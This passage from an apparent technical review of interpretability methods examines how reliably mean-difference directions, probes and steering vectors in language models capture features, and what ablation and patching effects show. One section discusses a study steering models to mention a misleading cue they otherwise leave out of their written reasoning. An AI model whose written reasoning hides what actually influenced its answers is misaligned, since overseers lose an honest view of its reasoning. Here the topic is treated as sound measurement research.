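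They used ten topics to choose a layer for each model and language, and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They split the fifteen at random into groups of seven and eight, computed a direction from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two directions over 100 splits. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group, because errors specific to that topic would otherwise have affected both directions and inflated the agreement.

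They also trained logistic regression probes on the ten selection topics and tested them on the other fifteen. The table gives the range over the four models for activations at each message's last token. The cosines and shares removed are calculated by applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the agreements.

| Language | Split-half agreement | Cosine with the limit | Contrast removed | Probe accuracy at the same layers |
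|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.92–0.96 | 85–93% | 96.7–100% |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.86–0.93 | 74–86% | 76.7–86.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.43–0.76 | 18–57% | 62.5–74.2% |

Said and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the formula may not hold for these activations. The lowest Yoruba figure is especially uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.302, so the two halves may not agree at all. At the upper end, the corrected cosine would be 0.68.

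Even so, the probe at that layer classified 62.5 percent of new Yoruba messages correctly (interval 54 to 72 percent), and the probes beat chance at every selected layer. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may offer different clues to sentiment, but did not test this. Sampling noise alone could also produce this result because, as the worked example shows, a direction can classify well even when most of its length is error.

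Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different divisions of the topics into selection and evaluation sets, and the order of the languages was stable. English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 cases where every language had a usable layer. Individual values varied much more, with Yoruba agreement ranging from −0.117 to 0.275 for the smallest Gemma model. In the main analysis, averaging activations over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered agreement in English and Hausa and had mixed effects in Yoruba.

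The cause of the language differences is unclear. Agreement is lower in languages whose words the models' tokenizers split into more tokens, with an average of 1.1 per word in English, about 2 in Hausa, and nearly 3 in Yoruba. But three languages are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how much text in each language the models were trained on. In each language, three authors wrote separate blocks of topics, so a split by topic also partly compares authors.

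Said and colleagues also compared the stability of mean differences and probe weights on the same splits and layers, after converting the weights back to the original coordinates. Mean differences agreed better in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and token method, and the 95 percent interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. For the smallest Gemma model in English, agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Hausa, the values were 0.609 and 0.148.

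This comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because it used the layers where they had agreed best on the selection topics. The probes also used a single penalty strength. Still, the size of the gap matters for ablation. Each half contained about 60 messages, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so many different sets of probe weights could separate the messages. As the previous section showed, a probe's weights can also have a different limit from the mean difference. Split-half agreement measures only how close an estimate is to its own limit.

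### Reliable but wrong

Agreement measures whether a new sample would give a similar direction (reliability), but not whether that direction represents the intended feature (validity).

Said and colleagues found a clear example in AfroLlama's Yoruba activations, averaged over all tokens. At layer 2, split-half agreement on the selection topics was 0.943, higher than any figure in the table above, but the supposed sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. They computed the length direction by averaging the two messages in each pair and contrasting long pairs with short ones, so it could not have come directly from the difference between pleased and annoyed messages. Presumably the pleased and annoyed messages differed systematically in length.

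The Spearman–Brown formula would give this estimate a cosine of 0.99 with its limit. That figure is probably correct, but the limit is almost exactly the length direction. If the true sentiment direction were perpendicular to it, the cosine between the sentiment direction and the estimate could be at most √(1 − 0.997²), or 0.08. Ablating the estimate would then remove no more than 0.6 percent of the sentiment contrast.

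To avoid such cases, Said and colleagues accepted only layers where the sentiment and length directions had an absolute cosine below 0.15. No layer passed for this model, language and token method. When they relaxed the limit to 0.20, a late layer passed, with an agreement of 0.385 on the evaluation topics. This check covers only length, so other unintended differences between the messages could still affect the selected directions.

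### Agreement as a ceiling

When researchers compare directions for two different things, sampling error lowers the cosine between them. If the estimates have cosines c₁ and c₂ with their own limits, those limits have a cosine ρ, and the errors are independent, the observed cosine is about

ρc₁c₂.

Even if the limits are identical, we should expect an observed cosine of only c₁c₂. We can estimate this ceiling from split-half agreement.

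In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used such a ceiling to study how models respond when one kind of medical error is worse than another. They asked four models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts specified how much worse it was to miss a patient who would develop diabetes than to flag one who would not, or the reverse.

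They computed one direction for raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and another for raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way. The two directions should be roughly opposite if the model encoded which error to avoid, and should coincide if it encoded only the size of the number. In Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine stayed close to the split-half ceiling through the first 30 layers, then fell to around 0.8, so the directions differed in later layers but never became opposites.

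Liu and colleagues' ceiling is slightly too low because it comes from comparing directions estimated from half the training patients, while the main comparison used all of them. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula would raise it. The same patients also contributed to both directions, so the directions may share some errors. With about 300 patients in each half, neither issue is likely to change the main result.

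Shared errors can raise a cosine above its expected ceiling, c₁c₂. Said and colleagues translated the Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared directions from the original and back-translated texts. The observed cosine exceeded the ceiling in all 15 comparisons. For the smallest Gemma model in Yoruba, the split-half agreements were 0.101 and 0.242, which imply a ceiling of 0.27, but the observed cosine was 0.44. The back-translated texts came from the same original sentences, so the two directions in each comparison probably shared much of their error.

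The cosines between directions from native and independently translated texts were mostly below the ceiling. For the E4B version of Gemma in Hausa, native and human-translated texts gave a cosine of 0.43, and the ceiling was 0.74. Their ratio gives an estimate of 0.58 for ρ. However, the interval for the observed cosine, from −0.02 to 0.88, is too wide to tell whether the limits differ.

### What counts as chance

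Liu and colleagues plotted the typical cosine of two random directions in d dimensions, 1/√d, as a band around zero to show the chance baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, this value is 0.016. Ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.1 removes only 1 percent of the contrast, even though 0.1 is more than six times the chance value.

The 1/√d baseline assumes that chance directions are equally likely to point anywhere. That is true of a control vector drawn from a normal distribution, but directions estimated from data tend to point where activations vary most, even if the labels are meaningless. The typical cosine between two such directions is about

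√tr(Σ²) / tr Σ,

which equals 1/√d only when all directions have the same variance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. Two estimates made of pure noise would have a typical cosine of 0.08, five times the usual baseline, so a cosine of 0.1 would no longer be surprising. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction many times gives a better baseline here, because the shuffled estimates have the same uneven noise as the real one.

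Uneven variance also affects how much ablating an uninformative estimate removes. If u is one of the 40 high-variance directions, ablating an estimate that consists only of this noise removes 1.2 percent of the feature's contrast on average, compared with 0.02 percent for a direction drawn uniformly at random.

### What agreement implies about the true direction

Suppose that two estimates have cosines c₁ and c₂ with u, and let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the same angles. The angle between the estimates can't exceed the sum of their angles to u or be smaller than the difference, so

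c₁c₂ − s₁s₂ ≤ v₁·v₂ ≤ c₁c₂ + s₁s₂.

If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, the cosine between them can be as low as 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so two good estimates can disagree considerably if their errors point in opposite directions. If their errors are independent, the expected cosine between them is 0.81. If each estimate instead has a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction, the lower limit falls just below zero, so the estimates could be perpendicular.

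The same inequality applies when a researcher compares an estimate with an imperfect reference. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the reference, and the reference has a cosine of 0.9 with u, the estimate's cosine with u could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. Ablating the estimate could therefore remove as little as 38 percent of the true contrast, although applying the c² rule to its cosine with the reference would give 81 percent.

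Low agreement does reveal something about the truth without any assumption of independence. If two estimates have a cosine of r, at least one of them has a cosine with u of no more than

√((1 + r)/2),

because u can't be closer to both than the direction halfway between them. At r = 0.10, this limit is 0.74, so at least one estimate would remove no more than 55 percent of the contrast.

High agreement between two estimates does not guarantee that either is close to u. Two identical estimates can both be perpendicular to u, and a confound present in all the data produces the same kind of error in both. In the earlier film review example, positive reviews were also longer, so as the dataset grows, the estimate's cosine with sentiment approaches only 0.8, even though split-half agreement approaches 1.

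If the sampling error is perpendicular to both sentiment and length, the squared cosines multiply. Suppose split-half agreement in this example is 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the estimate then has a squared cosine of 0.93 with the limit, and the limit has a squared cosine of 0.64 with sentiment. Ablating the estimate would remove about 0.93 × 0.64, or 60 percent, of the sentiment contrast on new reviews of matched length, whereas we would expect 93 percent from split-half agreement alone.

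## What does a large effect show when the overlap is partial?

A large effect shows that the model's output depends on something the ablation changed. When v only partly overlaps the true direction u, the effect may come from the part of v orthogonal to u, and it can be several times larger than the effect of ablating u itself. A high cosine reduces this risk, but the size of the reduction depends on how sensitive the output is to u and to other directions.

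### How the off-target component produces an effect

Take some output of the model, such as the log-odds of one answer over another, and let g be its gradient at the activation x. The gradient lists how fast the output rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. A small change in the activation changes the output by about the dot product of g with that change. Ablation changes the activation by −(v·x)v, so to first order the output changes by

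−(v·x)(c g_u + s g_w),

where g_u = g·u and g_w = g·w are the output's sensitivities to movement along u and along w. The term with g_u is the effect of the on-target component, and the term with g_w is the effect of the off-target component.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 0.8 and s = 0.6, and that the activation has a = 1 along u and b = 0 along w. Suppose also that the output is five times as sensitive to w as to u, with g_u = 0.2 and g_w = 1. Then v·x is 0.8, and the output falls by

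0.8 × (0.16 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

Only 0.13 of this 0.61 fall is on-target. Ablating u itself would have lowered the output by 0.20, so treating the whole fall as the feature's effect would overestimate that effect about threefold.

Most of the fall comes from the model's response to the value of −0.48 that ablation creates along w. The error can also reverse the sign of the effect. If g_w = −1, ablating v raises the output by 0.35, although ablating u still lowers it by 0.20.

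The formula is approximate when the gradient changes between x and x'. It becomes exact if g is the average gradient along the straight line between them. Using the average instead of the gradient at x matters on an activation plateau, where the gradient at x can be close to zero even though a larger movement would change the output a lot.

### When the on-target part must dominate

A researcher who knows c usually doesn't know w. But g_w can't exceed the length of the part of g that is perpendicular to u, which we can write as ‖g_⊥‖. The on-target part must therefore be the larger of the two if

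c|g_u| > s‖g_⊥‖.

If k is the cosine between g and u, this condition simplifies to c² + k² > 1. At c = 0.9, k must be above about 0.44, and at c = 0.99, above about 0.14. In the worked example k is at most 0.196, so c would have to be above 0.98 to guarantee that the on-target part dominates.

Few ablations are likely to meet this condition, because an output usually depends on many things besides one feature. But the condition covers the worst case, in which w points exactly in the direction the output is most sensitive to. If w is noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, g_w is typically only ‖g_⊥‖/64. With c = 0.8 and k = 0.1, the on-target part is then nearly nine times the off-target part, even though the condition is far from met.

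The source of the error therefore matters as much as its size. Ablating the estimate will rarely have a large off-target effect if the error is evenly spread noise. The effect may be large if the error comes from a confound, since the model may well use a property that differs between the groups of examples, such as length or topic. Real sampling noise falls between these cases because it favours high-variance directions.

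Even when the on-target part dominates, it can be a wrong estimate of the effect of ablating u, because it equals (ca + sb)c g_u, which depends on b. If b were 10 in the example, v·x would be 6.8 and the on-target part alone would be 1.09, which is more than five times the effect of ablating u.

### The derailing direction in Llama 3.3 70B

The ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* shows what a large effect can and can't establish when the true direction is unknown. The study tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model derailed on 42 of them, meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The direction v was the difference in means between derailed and other responses, taken at the last token of the prompt.

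Each run estimated v on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. In both runs, ablating v more than halved the number of derailments, while ablating a random direction hardly changed it. With v ablated, 14 responses stopped derailing and 2 started in the first run, and 18 stopped and none started in the second. With a random direction ablated, 3 stopped and 1 started in the first run, and no response's label changed in the second.

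Steering gave a consistent result. Adding multiples of v at layer 40 raised the derailment rate from 0 percent at the most negative strength to 40 percent at zero and 86 percent at the most positive. The largest added vectors were about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so they provide little evidence about ordinary variation along v, but the rate also rose steadily at the weaker strengths.

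These results are good evidence that something in v matters for derailing, and they make sampling noise an unlikely cause. The two directions have a cosine of 0.82, so if their errors are independent, about 82 percent of each one's squared length lies along a shared direction. The errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so noise could explain both results only if the model happened to be sensitive to two unrelated errors, each with the sign that reduces derailing.

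They don't show that the shared direction represents a single feature, or which one. The study also trained a probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. This probe predicted which requests would derail with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.87 for the probe on the 70B model. The requests that derailed were evidently more ambiguous, and any competent model might represent that. The difference in means would include this ambiguity in both halves, so we can't use the agreement between the halves to distinguish it from a decision to ask a question.

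The ambiguity may be a cause of derailing rather than a confound. A model could ask for clarification because it represents the request as ambiguous. Ablating v would then reduce derailing by removing a real cause, but the direction's name would be wrong. Ablating v on equally ambiguous requests of a different kind, such as vague factual questions, would test this. If the model stopped asking for clarification there too, v would not be specific to awkward premises.

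The random control is also weaker than it looks. The study treats the changed wording of most responses as evidence that the deletion had a real impact on the model. But one different word early in a response can alter everything after it, so even a very small disturbance can change most responses. The median activation at layer 40 had length 12.1 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If activations had no preferred directions, deleting a random direction would remove a component of length about 0.13, or 1 percent of the activation's length. The component along v could easily be many times larger.

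The study reasonably favours the difference in means over the ridge-regularised direction, because the two versions of the ridge direction had a cosine of only 0.29 with each other. But it doesn't report what ablating the ridge direction does. A similar fall in derailments would have shown that directions with little in common can produce the same effect.

### Different vectors with similar effects

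Steering experiments have already produced results of this kind. To first order, adding αv changes the output by α(g·v), where g is the output's gradient, so two vectors with the same dot product with g have the same effect even if they otherwise differ. Two perpendicular vectors can both have a cosine as high as 0.71 with g. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with g and their components perpendicular to g are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.04.

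*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of building a vector that steers a model to mention a misleading cue in its written reasoning. The models were given multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Two of the vectors were differences in means, one from the model's own responses and one from templates. The other two were trained by gradient descent to make the model likely to write a chosen text.

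All four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue 24 to 28 percentage points more often on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. The optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences in means, with cosines no larger than 0.04 in absolute value. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared direction.

However, these two findings come from different experiments. The cosines are for vectors built from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and applied at layer 15. On those questions, the first difference-in-means vector raised the rate by only 6 points (90 percent interval ±9). It made 22 percent of responses start mentioning the cue and 16 percent stop, which looks more like a general disturbance than a specific increase in disclosure. On MMLU, 29 percent started and 3 percent stopped. The main similarity between the GPQA vectors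 may therefore be that they have little effect. The four MMLU vectors may also be nearly perpendicular, since they came from the same four methods, but the reported cosines don't establish that.

Another comparison in the study has a similar difficulty. A vector from a third dataset, BBH, also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. The BBH vector acted at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. The layers in between could turn the BBH vector's effect into something close to the MMLU vector, so the low cosine is weak evidence that the two work differently.

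### Are steering vectors non-identifiable?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues more generally that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output, so a successful steering experiment can't identify which direction represents a concept.

The proposition uses the Jacobian J, the table of slopes that connects the activation to the scores of all possible next tokens. To first order, steering by αv changes these scores by αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ or any multiple of it to v leaves the effect unchanged. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. The algebra is correct, but the result requires this null space to contain a nonzero vector.

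The paper doesn't establish that J has a useful null space. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies are far larger than the number of dimensions, so J could have full rank and no null space. Some models normalise the last activation, which removes its overall length and so gives J at least one direction with almost no effect. But that direction varies between prompts, and the claim requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt.

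Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space, meaning the directions that don't influence the output, from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found appreciable variance in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions and assigned the rest to the null space. Covariance measures where activations vary, not which changes to them affect the output. With one activation per prompt, the covariance of 200 activations can have at most 199 directions of nonzero variance in any model. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly verify that the null space of the covariance coincides with the set of directions that don't influence the output.

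In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and sentiment. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, using separate classifiers to score the generated text. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

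How much this proves depends on the length of v. The perpendicular vector had length 1, but v was a difference in means that had not been scaled to length 1. Adding the perpendicular vector would turn v by 45 degrees if v had length 1, but by only about 6 degrees (a cosine of 0.995) if v had length 10, and then we would expect a similar result. The researchers also didn't choose the perpendicular vectors from the null space, so the test mostly shows that adding a short random vector has a small effect.

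Two vectors that have no effect would look equivalent, so it also matters whether steering with v changed the scores at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but their effect-size tables compare steered outputs only with each other.

The comparison of v with the first principal component gives some reason for doubt. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 in Cohen's d across ten combinations of model and trait. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and if steering along it had a strong effect, choosing the other sign would reverse that effect. Such close agreement would therefore be surprising if the effects were strong, but not if neither vector did much.

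Agreement was also worse on some prompts. In a test across topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build v. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally make Cohen's d smaller.

A further test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the next-token scores moved. They moved 54 to 105 percent as far as they did when steering with v itself.

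Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this test as support, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further. But replacing v both removes v and adds another vector, while the perpendicular test only adds one. If the effects of the removal and the addition are roughly perpendicular, their sizes combine by the Pythagorean theorem. For formality in Llama, steering moved the scores by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64, which predicts √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 for the replacement. The measured value was 137, so the gap appears without any null space.

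The broader conclusion can hold without the proposition. A behavioural score, such as how formal a text is, has one gradient per prompt, and any change perpendicular to all those gradients leaves the score unchanged to first order. With 100 test prompts and one steered activation per prompt, these changes form a subspace with at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions. Even if such a test shows that v works, it can't rule out other directions that work too.

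### Why equal steering effects don't carry over to ablation

Vectors that steer equally well can have very different effects when ablated. Steering adds the same αv to every activation, so for a given α its effect depends only on g·v. The effect of ablation is −(v·x)(g·v), which also depends on v·x, the activation's component along v.

Suppose p and q are perpendicular unit vectors, with g·p = 1 and g·q = 0. Adding p then changes the output by the same amount as adding p + q. Ablation uses a unit vector, so p + q is first scaled to (p + q)/√2. If an activation has component 1 along p and y along q, ablating p lowers the output by 1, while ablating the mixed direction lowers it by (1 + y)/2. That is 0.5 when y = 0, 5 when y = 9, and 0 when y = −1.

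In this linear setting, if two directions both affect the output, ablating them has the same effect on every possible activation only if they are identical up to sign. Ablation is therefore, in principle, the better test for telling directions apart, provided that the researcher compares effects on each input, because different directions can still have the same average effect.

The optimised vectors in the chain-of-thought study may be an extreme case. They were trained by gradient descent for their effect when added to activations, without requiring normal activations to vary along them. If activations have almost no component along such a vector, ablating it would remove almost nothing, even if adding it steers the model well.

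### The interpretability illusion

A direction can also combine the two requirements for an effect, variation in v·x and sensitivity in g·v, from two unrelated sources. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called the result an interpretability illusion. They studied activation patching, which gives one input's activation the component along v that another input had:

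x_B' = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v.

If the output for input B then changes to match input A, researchers often conclude that v holds the feature that distinguishes the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues construct a misleading v as an equal mixture of two perpendicular unit vectors. The first is causally disconnected: the activations for the two inputs differ along it, but nothing downstream responds to that difference. The second is dormant: a change along it would affect the output, but the two activations have the same value along it. Suppose the activations differ by 4 along the disconnected vector. They then differ by 4/√2 along v, and patching along v moves the activation by 2 along each vector. The movement along the dormant vector changes the output, so v appears to hold a feature the model uses, even though neither vector normally carries that feature to the output.

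The same arithmetic applies to ablation. Let u be the disconnected vector and w the dormant one, so c and s are both 0.71 and g_u is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0, ablating v changes the output by −0.5g_w, while ablating u would not change it. The entire effect is off-target, even though v has a cosine of 0.71 with u, which perfectly distinguishes the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues expect this problem in the MLP layers of a transformer, which expand each activation into a longer list of numbers and then compress it with a matrix. The matrix sends many directions to zero, which makes them disconnected. They tested GPT-2 on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Using gradient descent, they found a single direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the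 task.

They also found the illusion in factual recall, where patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit to a weight matrix. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact through layers that don't appear to store it. For the name task, they found a direction in the residual stream that held up under further tests, and they argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. Most directional ablations act on the residual stream, so the problem may be less common for them.

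Makelov and colleagues test for the illusion by splitting v into the part that the compression sends to zero and the remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. If v is genuine, they expect this to work about as well as patching along v.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject directions that both sides consider genuine. They use a small network from the original paper that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the genuine direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory one.

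The third unit's direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues patch to make an input of 1 give the output for an input of 5. Patching along the full direction gives 5, but patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the test would classify the genuine direction as illusory.

The result depends on scaling. The patching formula assumes a unit vector, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. After scaling it to length 1, patching gives exactly 5 and the objection no longer holds. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would strengthen their case, but in this example it does the opposite. Scaling doesn't fix the test either, because the illusory direction then passes too. It is more useful to check the second unit, which is zero for every input in this network, so any method that relies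 on changing it uses a pathway the network never uses.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful representation can include such directions. This fits the distinction between written and used directions, since a feature's written direction can have a large part that no later layer uses. So a disconnected part in v isn't evidence of an error. The problem arises when v also contains a part that doesn't normally vary with the feature but strongly affects the output.

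They also object that the effects are small. In the name task, patching the MLP directions produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although GPT-2 itself solves 91.6 percent of the problems. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The weak result on answers is a fair reason to doubt that these directions control the behaviour, but it doesn't affect the argument about how a misleading direction can arise.

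### Controls for the off-target component

Ablating a random direction can remove much less variance than ablating v. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 4,096 directions had variance 100 and the rest had variance 1, so ablating a uniformly random direction removes a variance of about 2 on average. If v is one of the 40, ablating it removes a variance of 100 and moves activations about seven times as far.

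A better comparison uses directions along which the activations have components about as large as those along v. A researcher can draw a random vector, multiply it by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix to tilt it toward high-variance directions, remove its component along v, and scale it to length 1. The researcher keeps the vector only if its average squared dot product with the activations is close to the average for v. This average reflects the mean of the activations as well as their variance, and matching it makes the typical size of the deletion about the same.

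If v still has a much larger effect than many such directions, the effect is probably not due to the size of the deletion or a general sensitivity to high-variance directions. A confound could still be responsible, because w would then be a specific property that the model uses, and random directions would rarely contain much of it.

Testing for a confound requires a reference direction u, perhaps from a cleaner dataset. Ablating u and w separately can miss the confound. The next table uses the earlier example, with c = 0.8, a = 1, b = 0, g_u = 0.2 and g_w = 1.

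| What is subtracted from the activation | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| Its component along v | 0.61 |
| Its component along u | 0.20 |
| Its component along w | 0 |
| Its components along both u and w | 0.20 |
| Only the on-target component of the v ablation, c(v·x)u | 0.13 |
| Only the off-target component of the v ablation, s(v·x)w | 0.48 |

Ablating w has no effect because the activation has no component along w, yet w accounts for most of the effect of ablating v. A researcher who ablates w alone might therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The interventions in the last two rows avoid this mistake by keeping the coefficient v·x from the original ablation but subtracting only the on-target or off-target component of v. To first order, their effects add up to the effect of ablating v, so they show how much of that effect is on-target.

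If the reference direction u is also inexact, w will contain some of the true feature, and the test will count that part's effect as off-target.

A researcher without a reference can still use this method to separate the part that two estimates share from the rest. For the derailing directions, the direction halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.95 with each. Subtracting only the part of the deletion along this shared direction, on new requests, would show whether that part accounts for the fall in derailments. This test wouldn't remove a bias common to both halves, such as the ambiguity of the requests.

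### Intended and unintended effects of ablating autoencoder features

Measuring what else an ablation changes can reveal off-target effects even when no reference direction exists. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) does this for two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. A standard autoencoder detects a feature from the dot product of the activation with a learned vector, so long activations tend to score highly on many features at once. The alternative relies mostly on the cosine between the two, which doesn't depend on the activation's length. This cosine doesn't measure how close an estimated direction is to the true one.

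For each concept, they ablated the entries that best predicted it, then divided the effect on that concept by the unintended effect on other concepts.

| Entries ablated | Standard autoencoder | Cosine-based autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

Ablating 500 entries had a somewhat larger intended effect in the standard autoencoder (0.44) than in the cosine-based one (0.37), but also a much larger unintended effect (0.30 compared with 0.017). The standard autoencoder's ablation affected other concepts about two-thirds as much as the intended one, so its larger intended effect is not good evidence that its entries capture the concepts better.

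Naihin and Stambler attribute the unintended effects to entries that respond mainly to the length of the activation. Most of the standard autoencoder's entries had no counterpart in the other dictionary, and when these unmatched entries fired, 86 percent of the time it was on the longest quarter of activations. This explanation is plausible, but the ablation results don't isolate those entries. The measure also resembles Targeted Probe Perturbation, one of the two scores that Chanin found unreliable when tests ablated 500 entries.

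The advantage did not hold for every concept. In a separate check with Python code and French text, both autoencoders had an entry that responded strongly to the concept but not to other text. Ablating up to ten of the most selective entries had almost no effect on unrelated text in either case.

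## What does a small or null effect show?

For a null effect to show that the model doesn't need a feature, the ablation must have removed the feature, and nothing later in the network can have replaced it. Ablating an estimated direction often fails to remove the feature, and a new probe may read it from the ablated activations almost as well as before.

If ablating a sentiment direction leaves a model's answers unchanged, the model may not use sentiment for this task. But the ablation may also have removed too little of the contrast, perhaps not enough to move any answer across a threshold. The activation may still represent sentiment in another form that the deleted direction doesn't capture, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. Only the first explanation means that the feature is unimportant.

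### Why a feature stays readable

As the formulas for ablation showed earlier, only one number in the plane of u and w survives, cb − sa. If two groups differ by Δ along u and are equal along w, they differ by sΔ in this number. If the noise along u and w is independent, with standard deviations σ_u and σ_w, the ratio of gap to noise for a refitted probe is

sΔ / √(s²σ_u² + c²σ_w²).

As an invented example, suppose the gap is 4, the noise is Gaussian and σ_u is 1. The best probe is then 98 percent accurate before the ablation. The table shows the accuracy of a probe refitted afterwards.

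| Cosine c | Contrast removed | Refitted accuracy, σ_w = 1 | Refitted accuracy, σ_w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At a cosine of 0.9, the ablation removes 81 percent of the contrast in both columns, but the probe in the second column loses only one point of accuracy. When activations barely vary along w, the ablation shrinks the signal and its noise together, so their ratio hardly changes. If σ_w were zero, s would cancel from the formula, and ablating at any cosine below 1 would leave the feature exactly as readable as before.

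A probe trained before the ablation does much worse than one refitted afterward. If inputs without and with the feature average 0 and 4 along u, the old probe's threshold is 2. After an ablation at c = 0.9, the averages are 0 and 0.76, so the old probe classifies nearly every input as lacking the feature. Refitting moves the threshold to 0.38.

Estimating the direction from more examples leaves less of the group difference after ablation, but the improvement is slow. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a group difference of length 10, ablating a direction estimated from 50 examples per class leaves enough of the difference for a refitted probe to classify with over 99.9 percent accuracy. A refitted probe still reaches 97 percent with 500 examples per class, and 74 percent with 5,000, where the cosine is above 0.99.

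### Equal means as the standard for removal

A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves this for any number of classes and all convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimises.

For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If all the class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat a constant. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the class means must be equal.

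Deleting an inexact estimate of the direction leaves a gap of s‖Δ‖ between two classes, so a refitted probe with enough data will beat a constant prediction. Removing a property with K classes can require deleting up to K − 1 directions. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a steering direction by ordinary projection is the smallest edit that meets the standard if the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Otherwise, LEACE can meet the standard with a smaller edit.

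Information about the class can remain even when the class means are equal. Suppose that along some coordinate one class is always at 0, while the other is at −3 a quarter of the time and at 1 the rest of the time. Both average 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from this coordinate. But if the classes are equally common, the rule "above 0.5 means the second class" is right 87.5 percent of the time. The AUC is 0.75, which illustrates He and colleagues' caveat that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal.

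A result in *LEACE* suggests that this matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies produced by BERT, an older language model, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings. A plausible reason is that the mean embeddings were equal for men and women overall but not within each profession.

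### Testing whether the ablation removed anything

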